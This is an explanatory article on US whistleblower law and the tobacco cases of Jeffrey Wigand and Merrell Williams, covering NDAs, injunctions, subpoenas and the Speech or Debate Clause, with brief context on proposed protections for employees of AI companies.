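# Tobacco and chemical industry whistleblowers and what their legal protections achieved

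## What kept company insiders from disclosing hazards?

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who takes evidence of illegal, unethical or dangerous conduct to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator, a reporter or a court. Some of the best-known cases come from the American tobacco and chemical industries. Scientists at these companies learned that a product or compound was harmful years before the public did, and most of them told no one outside the company. Congress and the states have since passed many laws to protect those who do speak. Employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now say they are being silenced in much the same way, and legislators are deciding which of the older protections to copy.

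In these cases, a company tests its own product and files the results, which only a few employees have read. Outsiders cannot check them because they lack the laboratory, the data and the workers' medical records, and a regulator mostly sees what the company chooses or is required to submit. An employee who wants to contradict the company must use company documents to do it while on the company's payroll.

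### The tools of silence

Nearly all private employment in the United States is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. An employer who dislikes a chemist's memo can therefore fire the chemist without proving misconduct, and a chemist who challenges the firing must find a law that prohibits it.

Contracts can keep employees silent after they leave a company. In a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), an employee promises not to reveal the employer's information, often with no end date. Companies have legitimate reasons to use these agreements, such as protecting formulas and plans. A severance agreement offers pay or benefits to a departing employee, who has just lost an income, in return for promises that often include silence. Jeffrey Wigand, whom the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson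 fired as head of research in 1993, signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement after the company sued him and threatened his medical benefits, according to *Jeffrey Wigand*, a profile by the public-television documentary series Frontline. A non-disparagement clause goes further than confidentiality by barring the employee from criticising the company, even with facts that are already public.

Under trade-secret law, a company can sue anyone who reveals its trade secrets, even if that person never signed a confidentiality agreement, and can ask a judge to forbid further disclosure. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If toxicity data is in the same file as a formula, the company may claim that the whole file is a trade secret.

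Lawyer-client privilege shields confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a test result does not become privileged because someone sent it to the legal department. But an outsider can hardly tell privileged communications from unprotected facts without reading the document, and a company that runs its research through its lawyers can assert the privilege over a great deal of it. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege from communications that a client used to further a crime or fraud. Anyone seeking a document under this exception must first give a judge some reason to believe that the client did so.

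Court orders in lawsuits can also keep hazards secret. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give sworn testimony, judges often issue a protective order that limits who may see or use this material. A plaintiff's lawyers may then have proof of a danger to thousands of people outside the case but face penalties for contempt of court if they publish it.

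The last tool, a claim of tortious interference, targets the publisher. It can be brought against an outsider who knowingly induces someone to break a contract, and a broadcaster that persuades a former employee under an NDA to talk may face such a claim. The claim does not depend on the story being false, so accuracy, which defeats a libel suit, will not necessarily defeat it.

How much all this deters people is hard to measure, since nobody can count those who kept quiet. The recent evidence is mostly interviews. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that an overly restrictive or unclear nondisclosure agreement discourages disclosure. Even an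 unenforceable agreement can do so, because the employee does not know that a court would not enforce it. Finding out means paying a lawyer, and two of the specialists said this expense also deters people. One thought that employees feared being blacklisted across their field more than being punished in their current job.

GAO chose its interviewees by judgment, and they are people who see the troubled cases, so their answers are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, said they had dealt with people who refused to cooperate, or cooperated only in part, because of an NDA. Some agreements required signers to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

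### What an insider can set against them

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and a private contract does not excuse anyone from obeying it. A former employee who could not safely volunteer a fact may therefore have to state it under oath. The company can still ask the court to narrow the questions on grounds of privilege or trade secrecy.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that would defeat an important public interest, and federal agencies rely on this doctrine. FTC staff said in a 2023 memo that contract terms that impede the agency's investigations are unenforceable, and the Department of Labor has taken the same view of terms that bar workers from reporting unlawful conduct to it, according to GAO. These are the agencies' own interpretations of the law. A judge decides whether a given clause is enforceable, normally only after the employee has taken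 the risk of disclosing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, prohibits obstructing reports to it, including by contract. Obstruction violates this rule, Rule 21F-17, even if no one is actually silenced. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over efforts to impede reports. It can penalise the company, but it cannot give a fired employee the job back.

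To challenge a dismissal, an employee needs a legal claim of his or her own. Most states recognise an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy. The standard example is firing a worker for refusing to lie under oath. States differ a good deal on how far the exception extends beyond such cases, and it may not protect someone who warned of a danger that broke no rule.

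Retaliation statutes forbid employers to dismiss, demote, harass or otherwise penalize someone for disclosing wrongdoing or danger, but only if the disclosure is protected. To qualify, its content, its recipient and the worker who made it must all meet the statute's requirements. Many statutes still protect employees who turn out to be mistaken, if they sincerely believed what they disclosed and had reasonable grounds. The worker must also show that the disclosure caused the penalty. Some statutes require only that it was a contributing factor, meaning that it played any part in the employer's decision, while others require stronger proof of causation.

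Even a strong whistleblower statute leaves gaps, because it generally covers only what an employer does as an employer. According to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, such statutes usually don't cover tactics such as suing the whistleblower for defamation, referring them for criminal investigation on a pretext, or dragging out an internal investigation for years.

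### A law for each sector, and none for everyone

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 is the main whistleblower law for most civilian federal employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), it protects a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Disclosing such a danger is protected even if no one has broken a rule.

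Congress has protected private employees one industry or subject at a time rather than through a general whistleblower law, usually by adding an employee protection clause, which forbids retaliation, to a statute about something else. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 18 industry-specific statutes in *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*. Its *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) covers forty laws, but that figure includes discrimination laws and rules for public employees.

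| Statute and year of its clause | Whose employees | What they may report | Time to file | Can the worker sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | Most private employers | Workplace safety and health | 30 days | No; only the Labor Secretary can |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act, 1994 | Railroads and their contractors | Breaches of rail safety law, and hazardous conditions | 180 days | Yes, after 210 days without a final decision |
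| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Publicly traded companies | Fraud against shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | 180 days | Yes, after 180 days without a final decision |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, 2008 | Makers and sellers of consumer products | Breaches of product safety law | 180 days | Yes, after 210 days without a final decision |
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 922, 2010 | Not limited to one industry | Breaches of securities law | Up to six years | Yes, directly |

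A company toxicologist who finds that a legal product harms its buyers may have no whistleblower protection, although a railroad worker who reports a hazardous condition in good faith is protected without having to name a violation. The Occupational Safety and Health Act concerns dangers to workers, Sarbanes-Oxley concerns dangers to investors, and the whistleblower clause for consumer products requires a breach of product safety law. Congress added that clause 15 years after Brown & Williamson fired Wigand, and the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes tobacco from its definition of a consumer product.

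State law fills some of the gaps. A Congressional Research Service memo that GAO describes has more than 1,400 entries on anti-retaliation provisions, and every state has at least one. But these provisions are also mostly limited to particular subjects (labour, government, the care of vulnerable people, transport, finance), so they may not protect a worker who reports a new kind of hazard.

The technology industry has no dedicated federal whistleblower statute, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, so its employees must rely on laws on workplace safety or securities. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress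 Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) bases its case for a federal statute on that complaint. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch campaign for such a law, but the existing statutes mostly support the narrow point about illegality.

### Four ways the evidence comes out

Other people learn of hidden evidence of a hazard when someone reports it within the company, reports it to the government, or gives it to the press, or when a court orders it produced in a lawsuit.

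An internal report is the least risky kind of disclosure under contract law, since the information never leaves the company. Several statutes protect it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, allows employees to raise safety concerns with management, according to *Retaliation Protection by Subject*, published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA is the Labor Department agency that enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal statutes. However, the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation clause covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Internal reports are also weak in practice because the company still holds all the evidence and may do nothing with it. One specialist whom GAO interviewed said that some organisations put a known retaliator in charge of the reporting channel.

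Retaliation statutes give the strongest protection to people who report to the government, and an agency can follow up a tip by demanding documents. This works only if some agency has authority over the hazard, and even then the person reporting it may not be protected. The FTC, for example, takes tips from the public but has no statutory power to protect the people who send them. Agencies that promise confidentiality also warn that a court case may reveal the source's identity.

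Legal protection is weakest for insiders who go to the press, although the press can warn the public immediately. Some statutes protect only disclosures to named recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general, while others also protect public disclosure. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill now before Congress, would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want it to also cover public disclosure when other reporting has failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

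Courts can compel a company to produce documents without a whistleblower. A plaintiff who reaches discovery can obtain the company's own memos and question its scientists under oath, and a jury will find a company's memo harder to dismiss than the word of an employee with a grievance. But someone must first be injured, find a lawyer, and defeat any motions to dismiss. If the company settles, a protective order may keep the documents from everyone else. Plaintiffs also have to know what to ask for, and an insider can tell them. In practice, the routes to disclosure overlap. Wigand was already in touch with a CBS News producer when the Food and Drug Administration called him.

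### Timeline

The years up to 2010 are those in which Congress adopted each law's protection for whistleblowers.

- 1970: Occupational Safety and Health Act
- 1972: Clean Water Act
- 1974: Safe Drinking Water Act
- 1976: Solid Waste Disposal Act
- 1977: Clean Air Act
- 1978: Civil Service Reform Act (federal employees)
- 1980: Superfund Act (hazardous waste sites)
- 1989: Whistleblower Protection Act (federal employees)
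- 2002: Sarbanes-Oxley Act
- 2008: Consumer Product Safety Act
- 2010: Dodd-Frank Act
- 2022: California's Silenced No More Act takes effect
- 15 May 2025: Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, on the safety frameworks of AI developers
- Late September 2026: Grassley seeks unanimous consent to speed up the federal bill, which is still pending according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)

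## How did Brown and Williamson try to silence its former research chief, and how did he testify anyway?

Brown & Williamson hired Jeffrey Wigand as vice president for research and development on 1 January 1989. The company was then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States and a subsidiary of the British company BAT Industries. Wigand was a biochemist who had worked for nearly twenty years in health care and biotechnology and was new to tobacco. According to Brenner's (1996) Vanity Fair profile, *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, he had a salary of $300,000 a year, a staff of 243 and a budget of more than $30 million. Wigand said he took the job because the company wanted to develop a less harmful cigarette.

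Wigand began to have doubts some nine months later, after BAT's scientists met in Vancouver and discussed safer cigarettes. He testified that a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, deleted about 12 pages from the minutes. A smoker's lawyer could use talk of safer cigarettes in court as an admission that the others were less safe. Wells testified that the chief executive had told Wigand to revise the minutes himself. In 1992 a federal toxicology report linked coumarin, a flavouring in one of the company's pipe tobaccos, to tumours in rats and mice. Wigand said he asked Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, to remove it at once, and that Sandefur refused because sales would suffer. The company's lawyers called his accounts of these conversations false and said that it had used coumarin safely.

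Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and on 24 March the company fired Wigand, telling him that he communicated badly and performed poorly. Its personnel records showed good appraisals for his first three years and bad ones in the fourth, according to 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the CBS News report that eventually carried his interview. This fits Wigand's account that he became unwelcome once he asked awkward questions. His appraisals could also have worsened because he had tried his colleagues' patience. Brenner, who spent days with him, found him prickly and quick to anger. The reason for the firing made little legal difference, since no federal whistleblower statute clearly covered his warnings.

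### The second agreement

Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement while he worked for the company. When he left, his contract gave him severance pay and health cover for his family, including one of his daughters, who had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care.

Several months later the company sued Wigand for breach of contract. He had complained about his severance package, whose terms were confidential, to a friend at the company, who repeated the remarks to Wigand's former boss. The company did not accuse him of revealing anything about cigarettes. 60 Minutes reported that it then cut off his pay and health insurance, though Brenner and Frontline describe only a threat to his medical benefits. To settle the suit, he signed the lifelong agreement, which Brenner describes as so strict that saying anything about the company could breach it.

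The second agreement probably dates from 1993. Cornwell's *Whistleblower set to put a match to tobacco barons*, a newspaper report from the week Wigand first testified in Mississippi, gives that year. Brenner places the negotiations around October 1994, but she also writes that in February 1994 Wigand refused to discuss the company because of his severance agreement.

Wigand's severance payments ran until March 1995, so for two years he could have lost his income and his daughter's insurance. In April 1994 he watched on television as Sandefur swore to a congressional committee that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Wigand thought this was perjury but said nothing in public.

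The agreement also affected what he said under oath. While it was in force, a Justice Department lawyer questioned him about cigarettes and fires. Wigand said he followed the advice of Brown & Williamson's legal department and gave the company's position. He testified that a safe cigarette was impossible and that he knew of no fraud by the company. Brown & Williamson later cited this testimony as evidence that he was a liar. The testimony was a fair reason to question his credibility, but if his account is right, the company's own lawyers had helped produce it. Wigand told Brenner that he would probably have gone away quietly if the company had left him alone.

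### Secret help for the Food and Drug Administration

Lowell Bergman, a producer at 60 Minutes, had received a crate of leaked technical papers from another cigarette maker, Philip Morris, and needed a chemist to explain them. He met Wigand in Louisville in February 1994. Wigand would not discuss Brown & Williamson, but his agreements did not bar him from reading a competitor's documents, and CBS paid him about $1,000 a day to do it.

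The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about this work and asked Wigand to advise its experts on cigarette chemistry, promising to protect his identity. David Kessler, the agency's commissioner, was gathering evidence that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, which would allow the FDA to regulate them. Wigand taught Kessler about what the industry called impact boosting, in which manufacturers use ammonia compounds in the tobacco to help the lungs absorb nicotine faster. This strengthens the effect without adding nicotine.

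Wigand also helped the FDA ask for the right documents, which he could do without handing over any company documents himself. A tobacco company that received a broad demand for its nicotine research might send a truckload of paper with only a few relevant pages. With an insider's help, the agency could request specific papers, and by the end of summer 1994 it had thousands of pages of evidence, according to Frontline.

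It is unclear how much Brown & Williamson knew at the time about Wigand's contact with investigators. Frontline calls his meetings with Kessler secret, while 60 Minutes reported that he notified the company before he spoke to investigators from Congress and the FDA. The company may have known of the contact but not its extent. In April 1994 an anonymous caller twice threatened to harm Wigand's daughters if he did not leave tobacco alone, and Wigand began to carry a handgun. He said he did not know who the caller was, and the company denied any involvement.

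### Why CBS withheld the interview

By the summer of 1995 the severance payments had stopped, and Wigand was teaching science and Japanese at a Louisville high school for about $30,000 a year. In August he recorded an interview with Mike Wallace of 60 Minutes. Bergman had promised him in writing that CBS would not broadcast it without his permission.

CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned the programme's staff on 12 September that the interview could expose the network to a claim of tortious interference. Wigand would be breaking his contract with Brown & Williamson, but it could seek damages from CBS, even if everything he said was true. Bergman's note and the earlier consulting fees would have helped Brown & Williamson argue that CBS had courted him.

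Goodale (1995), a prominent media lawyer, observed in *'60 Minutes' v. CBS and Vice Versa* that there was apparently no reported case in which anyone had sued a news organisation for tortious interference alone over something it published. CBS therefore had no precedent to fear but also none to rely on, and recent lawsuits had been enormous. Philip Morris had sued ABC for $10 billion over a report on nicotine, and ABC had just settled. Texaco had gone into temporary bankruptcy after losing a tortious interference suit over a corporate takeover. Laurence Tisch, the chairman of CBS, had been a witness in that suit.

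Tisch's position made the decision look worse. His family's company also owned the cigarette maker Lorillard, whose chairman, his son Andrew, had sworn alongside Sandefur that nicotine was not addictive. CBS was also negotiating its sale to Westinghouse, and Tisch's company made nearly $1 billion from the sale. Tisch told Brenner that he had learned of the decision from the newspapers. Nobody has shown otherwise, and Kaden did consult an outside specialist in press law before the network acted. But she was weighing the risk of a lawsuit against CBS when its owners were about to sell it, and they had far more to lose than the journalists did.

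Cornwell wrote that Brown & Williamson had successfully threatened to sue CBS. Brenner says that no one had made such a threat when Kaden intervened, and later events probably explain the confusion. In early November, Wallace acknowledged that CBS lawyers had stopped the interview. The New York Daily News then printed parts of the transcript, and on 17 November Brown & Williamson warned CBS by letter that it would hold the network responsible for any libel in the transcript, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Warns CBS Over Story's Publication* (1995) reported. The story was also not ready to air when the lawyers intervened, because Bergman still wanted at least another month to check Wigand's claims, according to the American Journalism Review.

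On 26 January 1996, the Wall Street Journal published parts of a sealed deposition that Wigand had given in Mississippi. Wallace announced the same day that 60 Minutes would broadcast the interview, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, and it did so on 4 February. Since Wigand had made many of the same charges under subpoena, and another news organisation had already printed them, Brown & Williamson would have struggled to show that a CBS broadcast caused it much new harm. CBS also had new owners by then, which may have helped, but the timing of Wallace's announcement suggests that the Journal's story mattered more to the decision to broadcast. CBS still faced some risk, as a lawyer for Brown & Williamson said the day after the broadcast that the company was considering a suit against the network.

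### Kentucky against Mississippi

On 19 November 1995, CBS announced that it had promised Wigand it would cover the cost of any lawsuit arising from the interview. Two days later, Brown & Williamson sued him, but not CBS, in the Jefferson County Circuit Court in Louisville for theft, fraud and breach of contract. According to a New York Times report by Bill Carter, reprinted in the blog post *The media* (2011), the company alleged that Wigand had breached his contract by giving the interview and by giving documents to the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in October.

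On the day it filed suit, the company also obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Wigand from revealing anything more about it. Such an order keeps matters as they are until the court can hear both sides, so this one did not settle whether the agreements were valid. But it could keep Wigand from testifying days later, on 29 November, in a lawsuit in which Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, was trying to make tobacco companies pay for the treatment of smoking-related illness.

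Moore had issued a subpoena for Wigand, so Mississippi was demanding testimony that a Kentucky court had forbidden. A Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in Mississippi, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed*. The ruling allowed the deposition to go ahead, but the Kentucky order still stood, and Wigand lived in Kentucky. Ephraim Margolin, one of his lawyers, reportedly warned him that he could well go to jail when he got home.

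About 15 tobacco lawyers were waiting at the courthouse in Pascagoula, expecting that Wigand would not appear. He arrived very late and testified. The presiding judge, William Myers, sealed the testimony, so the public still could not read it. Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the order against Wigand on the same day. Brown & Williamson asked the Kentucky court to hold him in contempt, and the court set a hearing for 26 January.

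In early December the Kentucky Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal and suspended the order in the meantime, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995). But Brenner describes him as still under a restraining order at the end of January. Either the suspension was partial or brief, or a new order had replaced the old one.

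Three days after the company sued, federal grand juries in Washington and New York also subpoenaed Wigand. The Washington investigation was thought to concern whether tobacco executives had lied to Congress. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington allowed him to testify without first telling Brown & Williamson what he would say.

Meanwhile the company's suit moved to federal court under a statute for cases involving federal officers and people acting under their direction. On 24 January, in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand* (Simpson, 1996), the federal court in Louisville considered the company's request to send the case back to state court. By May the case was back before a state judge there. Wigand stayed out of jail. On the evening of 26 January, the date set for the contempt hearing, he was in a hotel room with Brenner, watching himself on the CBS Evening News.

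### The dossier

Brown & Williamson also tried to discredit Wigand as a witness. It hired the Investigative Group, a private investigation firm, and John Scanlon, a New York public-relations consultant. The investigators interviewed Wigand's relatives and former colleagues. Time's *Tobacco Blues* says two of them went to the home of a man who had worked with Wigand in the 1980s. He was out, and they told his wife they wanted his help with a "personality sketch".

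The result was a 500-page file called *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*. Its headings included unlawful activity, lies on his résumés, lies under oath and mental illness. Some allegations were serious, such as shoplifting and spousal abuse, but the investigators also recorded that he once sent back a damaged knife for repair and made a false claim of $95.20 for dry cleaning. Scanlon passed the material to reporters and editors he knew. After the Wall Street Journal published the deposition, the company's side gave the newspaper the whole file.

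The Journal checked the file, interviewing an investigator on Wigand's side for seven hours about the charges. On 1 February it reported that many of the serious allegations were backed by "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that some were demonstrably untrue, including the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for the company, replied that the file had no material inaccuracies and that the Journal had ignored scores of proven lies.

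Some of it was true. Wigand admitted to Brenner that he had walked out of a shop with a bottle of liquor in his pocket two days after one of the threats, and said the charge had been dismissed. His wife said he had struck her in the face during a quarrel, but he gave a different account of that night. These incidents had no bearing on whether coumarin caused tumours. The company had a legitimate interest in his honesty, since several of his charges against Sandefur rested on private conversations. That would have justified questioning him hard in court, but it did not require a publicist to spread his marital troubles around New York.

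The campaign also caused the company new legal trouble. Wigand sued it for invasion of privacy on 5 February. The Justice Department began investigating whether distributing the file amounted to witness intimidation, and in May Moore asked a court to make Scanlon testify, according to PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR*. At 60 Minutes, Scanlon's lobbying had at first persuaded the executive producer, Don Hewitt, that Wigand was a bad character. After weeks of lobbying, Hewitt decided that the broadcast should cover the smear campaign.

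### The company's case, and how it ended

Brown & Williamson did have a contract case. Wigand had signed confidentiality agreements before and after his dismissal. The company had helped him look for a new job and had paid him a six-figure salary until the spring of 1995. He recorded the interview a few months after the payments stopped. In the company's view, he had broken an agreement it had paid him to keep.

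The company also said that Wigand was selling himself as an expert witness to lawyers who were suing the industry. Payment could give a jury reason to be careful with his testimony, but it would not show that he was lying. CBS had paid him $12,000 for his work as an expert, according to the company, and ABC's lawyers had hired him to advise on the Philip Morris suit. Both jobs concerned Philip Morris, however, and 60 Minutes said that he refused to discuss Brown & Williamson for more than a year after CBS hired him. The company was still raising the issue after its lawsuit ended. The Clarion-Ledger's *Informant's Testimony Expected* (1999) reported that a company lawyer said he wanted to question Wigand about payments from a plaintiffs' lawyer in another smoking case.

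Wigand had two main defences. His lawyer, Richard Scruggs, said the company had extorted the second agreement by cutting off health cover for a sick child. Wigand also argued that the contract was invalid because it would have made him conceal illegal acts and crucial public health information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Delays Deposition of Whistle-Blower in Tobacco Case*. The first defence would have helped few other people because it depended on how the company got his signature. Since the second concerned what the agreement covered, a ruling in his favour might have helped employees with similar contracts.

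No court seems to have decided either point. The company began questioning Wigand under oath in its own headquarters tower in July 1996, while reporters watched on a delayed tape. Smith called Wigand's professional diary a fraud because it described 1989 meetings at a research centre that Smith said did not exist until the following year. On the tape, Wigand explained that people had used the centre's name before it became official in 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Case Marked by Series of Sound Bites*, the company made little headway that day. On 20 June 1997 the industry reached a national agreement with the state attorneys general who were suing it, which freed Wigand from the industry's lawsuits, according to Frontline. The Kentucky courts had restrained him while the suit was pending, but they apparently never finally ruled on whether his agreements were enforceable.

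### What let him speak, and what he lost

Wigand's most important help came from Mississippi, which was suing his former employer, subpoenaed him and fought for his evidence. Without that lawsuit, he would have faced the Kentucky order with no competing legal duty to testify. No whistleblower statute helped him. The judge sealed his testimony, and it became public only through a leak to the Wall Street Journal.

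Moore's support also brought Wigand help that few dismissed employees get. Scruggs, one of Mississippi's chief lawyers in the case, represented him without charge and hired the investigator Jack Palladino, who put a staff of seven to work on the dossier. Scruggs had his own reasons to help, since discrediting Wigand would have damaged Mississippi's case. Employees whose evidence is not useful in someone else's lawsuit cannot count on such help.

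Wigand made it a condition of appearing on 60 Minutes that CBS indemnify him against the cost of being sued, and CBS was still paying one of his lawyers in July 1996. The indemnity could not have protected him from being jailed for contempt, and it did not replace the severance pay and health coverage that had kept him quiet until they ran out.

Brown and Williamson had fired Wigand from his $300,000 job before he told anyone outside the company what he knew, although Frontline counts the job among his losses from blowing the whistle. He was already teaching when he recorded the interview. By speaking, he gave up any realistic chance of another senior research post and lost much of his private life. In January 1996 someone left a bullet in the family's mailbox, and his wife told him to leave the house because he had put them all in danger. He moved into a hotel under another name, with a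 bodyguard, and kept teaching. She soon filed for divorce.

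## Could stolen company documents lawfully be published?

In May 1994, while Wigand was still living on severance pay and saying nothing in public, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers reached Congress, newspapers and a university. They came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a Louisville law firm that defended the company against smokers' lawsuits. Much of Wigand's evidence was his word about private conversations, whereas Williams had documents, which he had no right to take.

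Merrell Williams joined the firm in 1988 at $9 an hour. He had a doctorate in theatre, a few paralegal classes and hardly any money, and his job was to read boxes of company records and mark the sensitive ones for review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco*, he carried papers out a few at a time, in a slit in the lining of his overcoat or in an old weight-loss corset under his shirt. He continued until the firm laid him off in 1992. He failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor.

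In 1993 Williams had a quintuple heart bypass, which he blamed on smoking and the stress of the job. He told the firm that he had copied documents, gave it a box that he said held the copies, and threatened to sue over his injuries. His lawyer demanded $2.5 million. The demand made it easy to portray Williams as a thief who wanted money, and he sometimes called himself a thief.

He had not given everything back. Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, and Richard Scruggs, who later represented Wigand, flew a set of the papers to Washington and gave it to Representative Henry Waxman, whose subcommittee had recently questioned the tobacco chief executives. The New York Times ran a story on 7 May. Five days later, a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine and anti-smoking activist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The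 only name in the return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon cigarette in the comic strip Doonesbury. Some accounts identify Mr. Butts as Williams, but the UCSF Industry Documents Library still describes the source as anonymous.

### What the papers showed

The best-known document is a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug," he wrote. Weeks before the memo became public, Sandefur had told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

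The papers ran from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. *Stubbing out the truth* (Glantz, 1996) describes them as showing that the parent company, BAT, had done honest and sophisticated research on nicotine and cancer, years ahead of the universities. In the 1960s BAT's managers regarded nicotine as a beneficial drug and smoking as an excellent way to deliver it. They hoped to find and remove the compounds in smoke that caused disease. In public the industry maintained that there was no evidence that smoking caused disease, and it secretly paid outside scientists to dispute the existing evidence.

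Glantz and four colleagues analysed the collection in five articles that filled almost an entire issue of the Journal of the American Medical Association in July 1995. The introductory article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, reported that lawyers had steered scientists away from some lines of research. It argued that a company with real doubts about whether smoking was harmful would have had no reason to fear new results. That inference is weaker evidence than Yeaman's memo, because a company could doubt that smoking was harmful and still worry about how a jury would interpret an unfavourable result.

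Williams had chosen which pages to copy, so his selection could have given a lopsided picture. Glantz added documents that Brown & Williamson had released to counter the press stories, papers that Congress had obtained, and some that had belonged to a former chief scientist of BAT. This brought the collection to about 10,000 pages.

### Kentucky: the orders against Williams

Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs sued Williams in a Kentucky state court in September 1993 for breach of contract and several torts, and asked for its documents back. The court ordered him to surrender any he still had and issued a temporary injunction that barred him from disclosing or using any information he had acquired in the job. Brown & Williamson joined the suit within days. The restrictions kept Williams from discussing the documents with his own lawyer.

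In April 1994 Judge Thomas Wine acknowledged that Williams might have found information that contradicted the company's public claims about smoking, but wrote that the end did not justify the means. He also said that what Williams did "could constitute" crimes, but this was a civil case and no prosecutor ever charged Williams.

These interim orders did not finally decide whether Williams's purpose could excuse the copying. But they bound him in the meantime, however important the papers were, and he risked jail for contempt if he passed on documents after September 1993.

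### Washington: Maddox v. Williams

Once the stories appeared, Brown & Williamson wanted to see the documents that Congress and the press had. Judge Wine authorised subpoenas to Waxman, Representative Ron Wyden, and reporters and news organisations, and the local court in Washington issued them in mid-May. The subpoenas required the two congressmen to bring the documents to the offices of the company's lawyers, where only those lawyers could ask questions. The congressmen took the matter to federal court and asked it to quash the subpoenas.

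In *Maddox v. Williams*, the federal judge Greene (1994) quashed Brown & Williamson's subpoenas to two members of Congress on 6 June. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause says that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about their legislative work. Greene held that this covered documents in a committee's investigation, even if somebody else had obtained them illegally, as long as the members had taken no part. He also held that a state court could not override the federal legislature.

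Greene also wrote, though he did not need to, that the company's "stolen property" might equally be a whistleblower's evidence, and that the company was using the subpoenas to intimidate Williams and the congressmen.

The appeals court upheld Greene's decision in August 1995, relying on the Speech or Debate Clause alone. In *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees* (Silberman, 1995), the court rejected Greene's second ground and disowned his remarks about the company's motives. It assumed that the documents were both stolen and privileged, and said nobody could seriously want to encourage people to steal documents for Congress.

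Silberman also doubted that Congress could keep every document it received. He gave the example of someone stealing a psychiatrist's records on an unpopular public figure and giving them to a committee. Brown & Williamson lost partly because it asked only to inspect and copy papers whose originals it apparently still had, and Silberman could not see how more copies would protect its property or its privilege. He left open whether a rightful owner could get stolen papers back from Congress.

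Other courts read the clause more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) notes that two other federal appeals courts, at least in criminal cases, allow investigators to see legislative documents that they could not use as evidence. Nobody outside Congress can rely on the clause, so the press had to fight its subpoenas on other grounds. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that a Virginia court refused to enforce the subpoena against USA Today because the company had neither shown that it needed the material nor tried other ways of getting it. That ruling let the newspaper keep its documents confidential, which is a separate question from whether it may publish them.

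### California: Brown & Williamson v. Regents

So many people asked Glantz for copies that he gave the papers to the university's library in San Francisco, which opened them to the public. The company learned where they were in January 1995, when a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer mentioned this in court. It demanded the documents and the library's records of who had read them, although California law keeps such records private. The company's investigators sat in the library and took notes on everyone who entered the special collections room, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

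The university refused, and Brown & Williamson sued. In mid-February a California trial court barred the library for three months from displaying or publishing the papers. At a hearing in late May the company asked the judge to issue an injunction against publication until trial, appoint a receiver to hold the documents, or order the library to hand them over. The university argued that the First Amendment and the public interest entitled it to make the documents available, and that they were already in the public domain.

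The court refused all three requests on 25 May. The library held copies that someone else had leaked, and the judge was reluctant to suppress information of such public importance. He extended the temporary ban by 20 days so the company could appeal.

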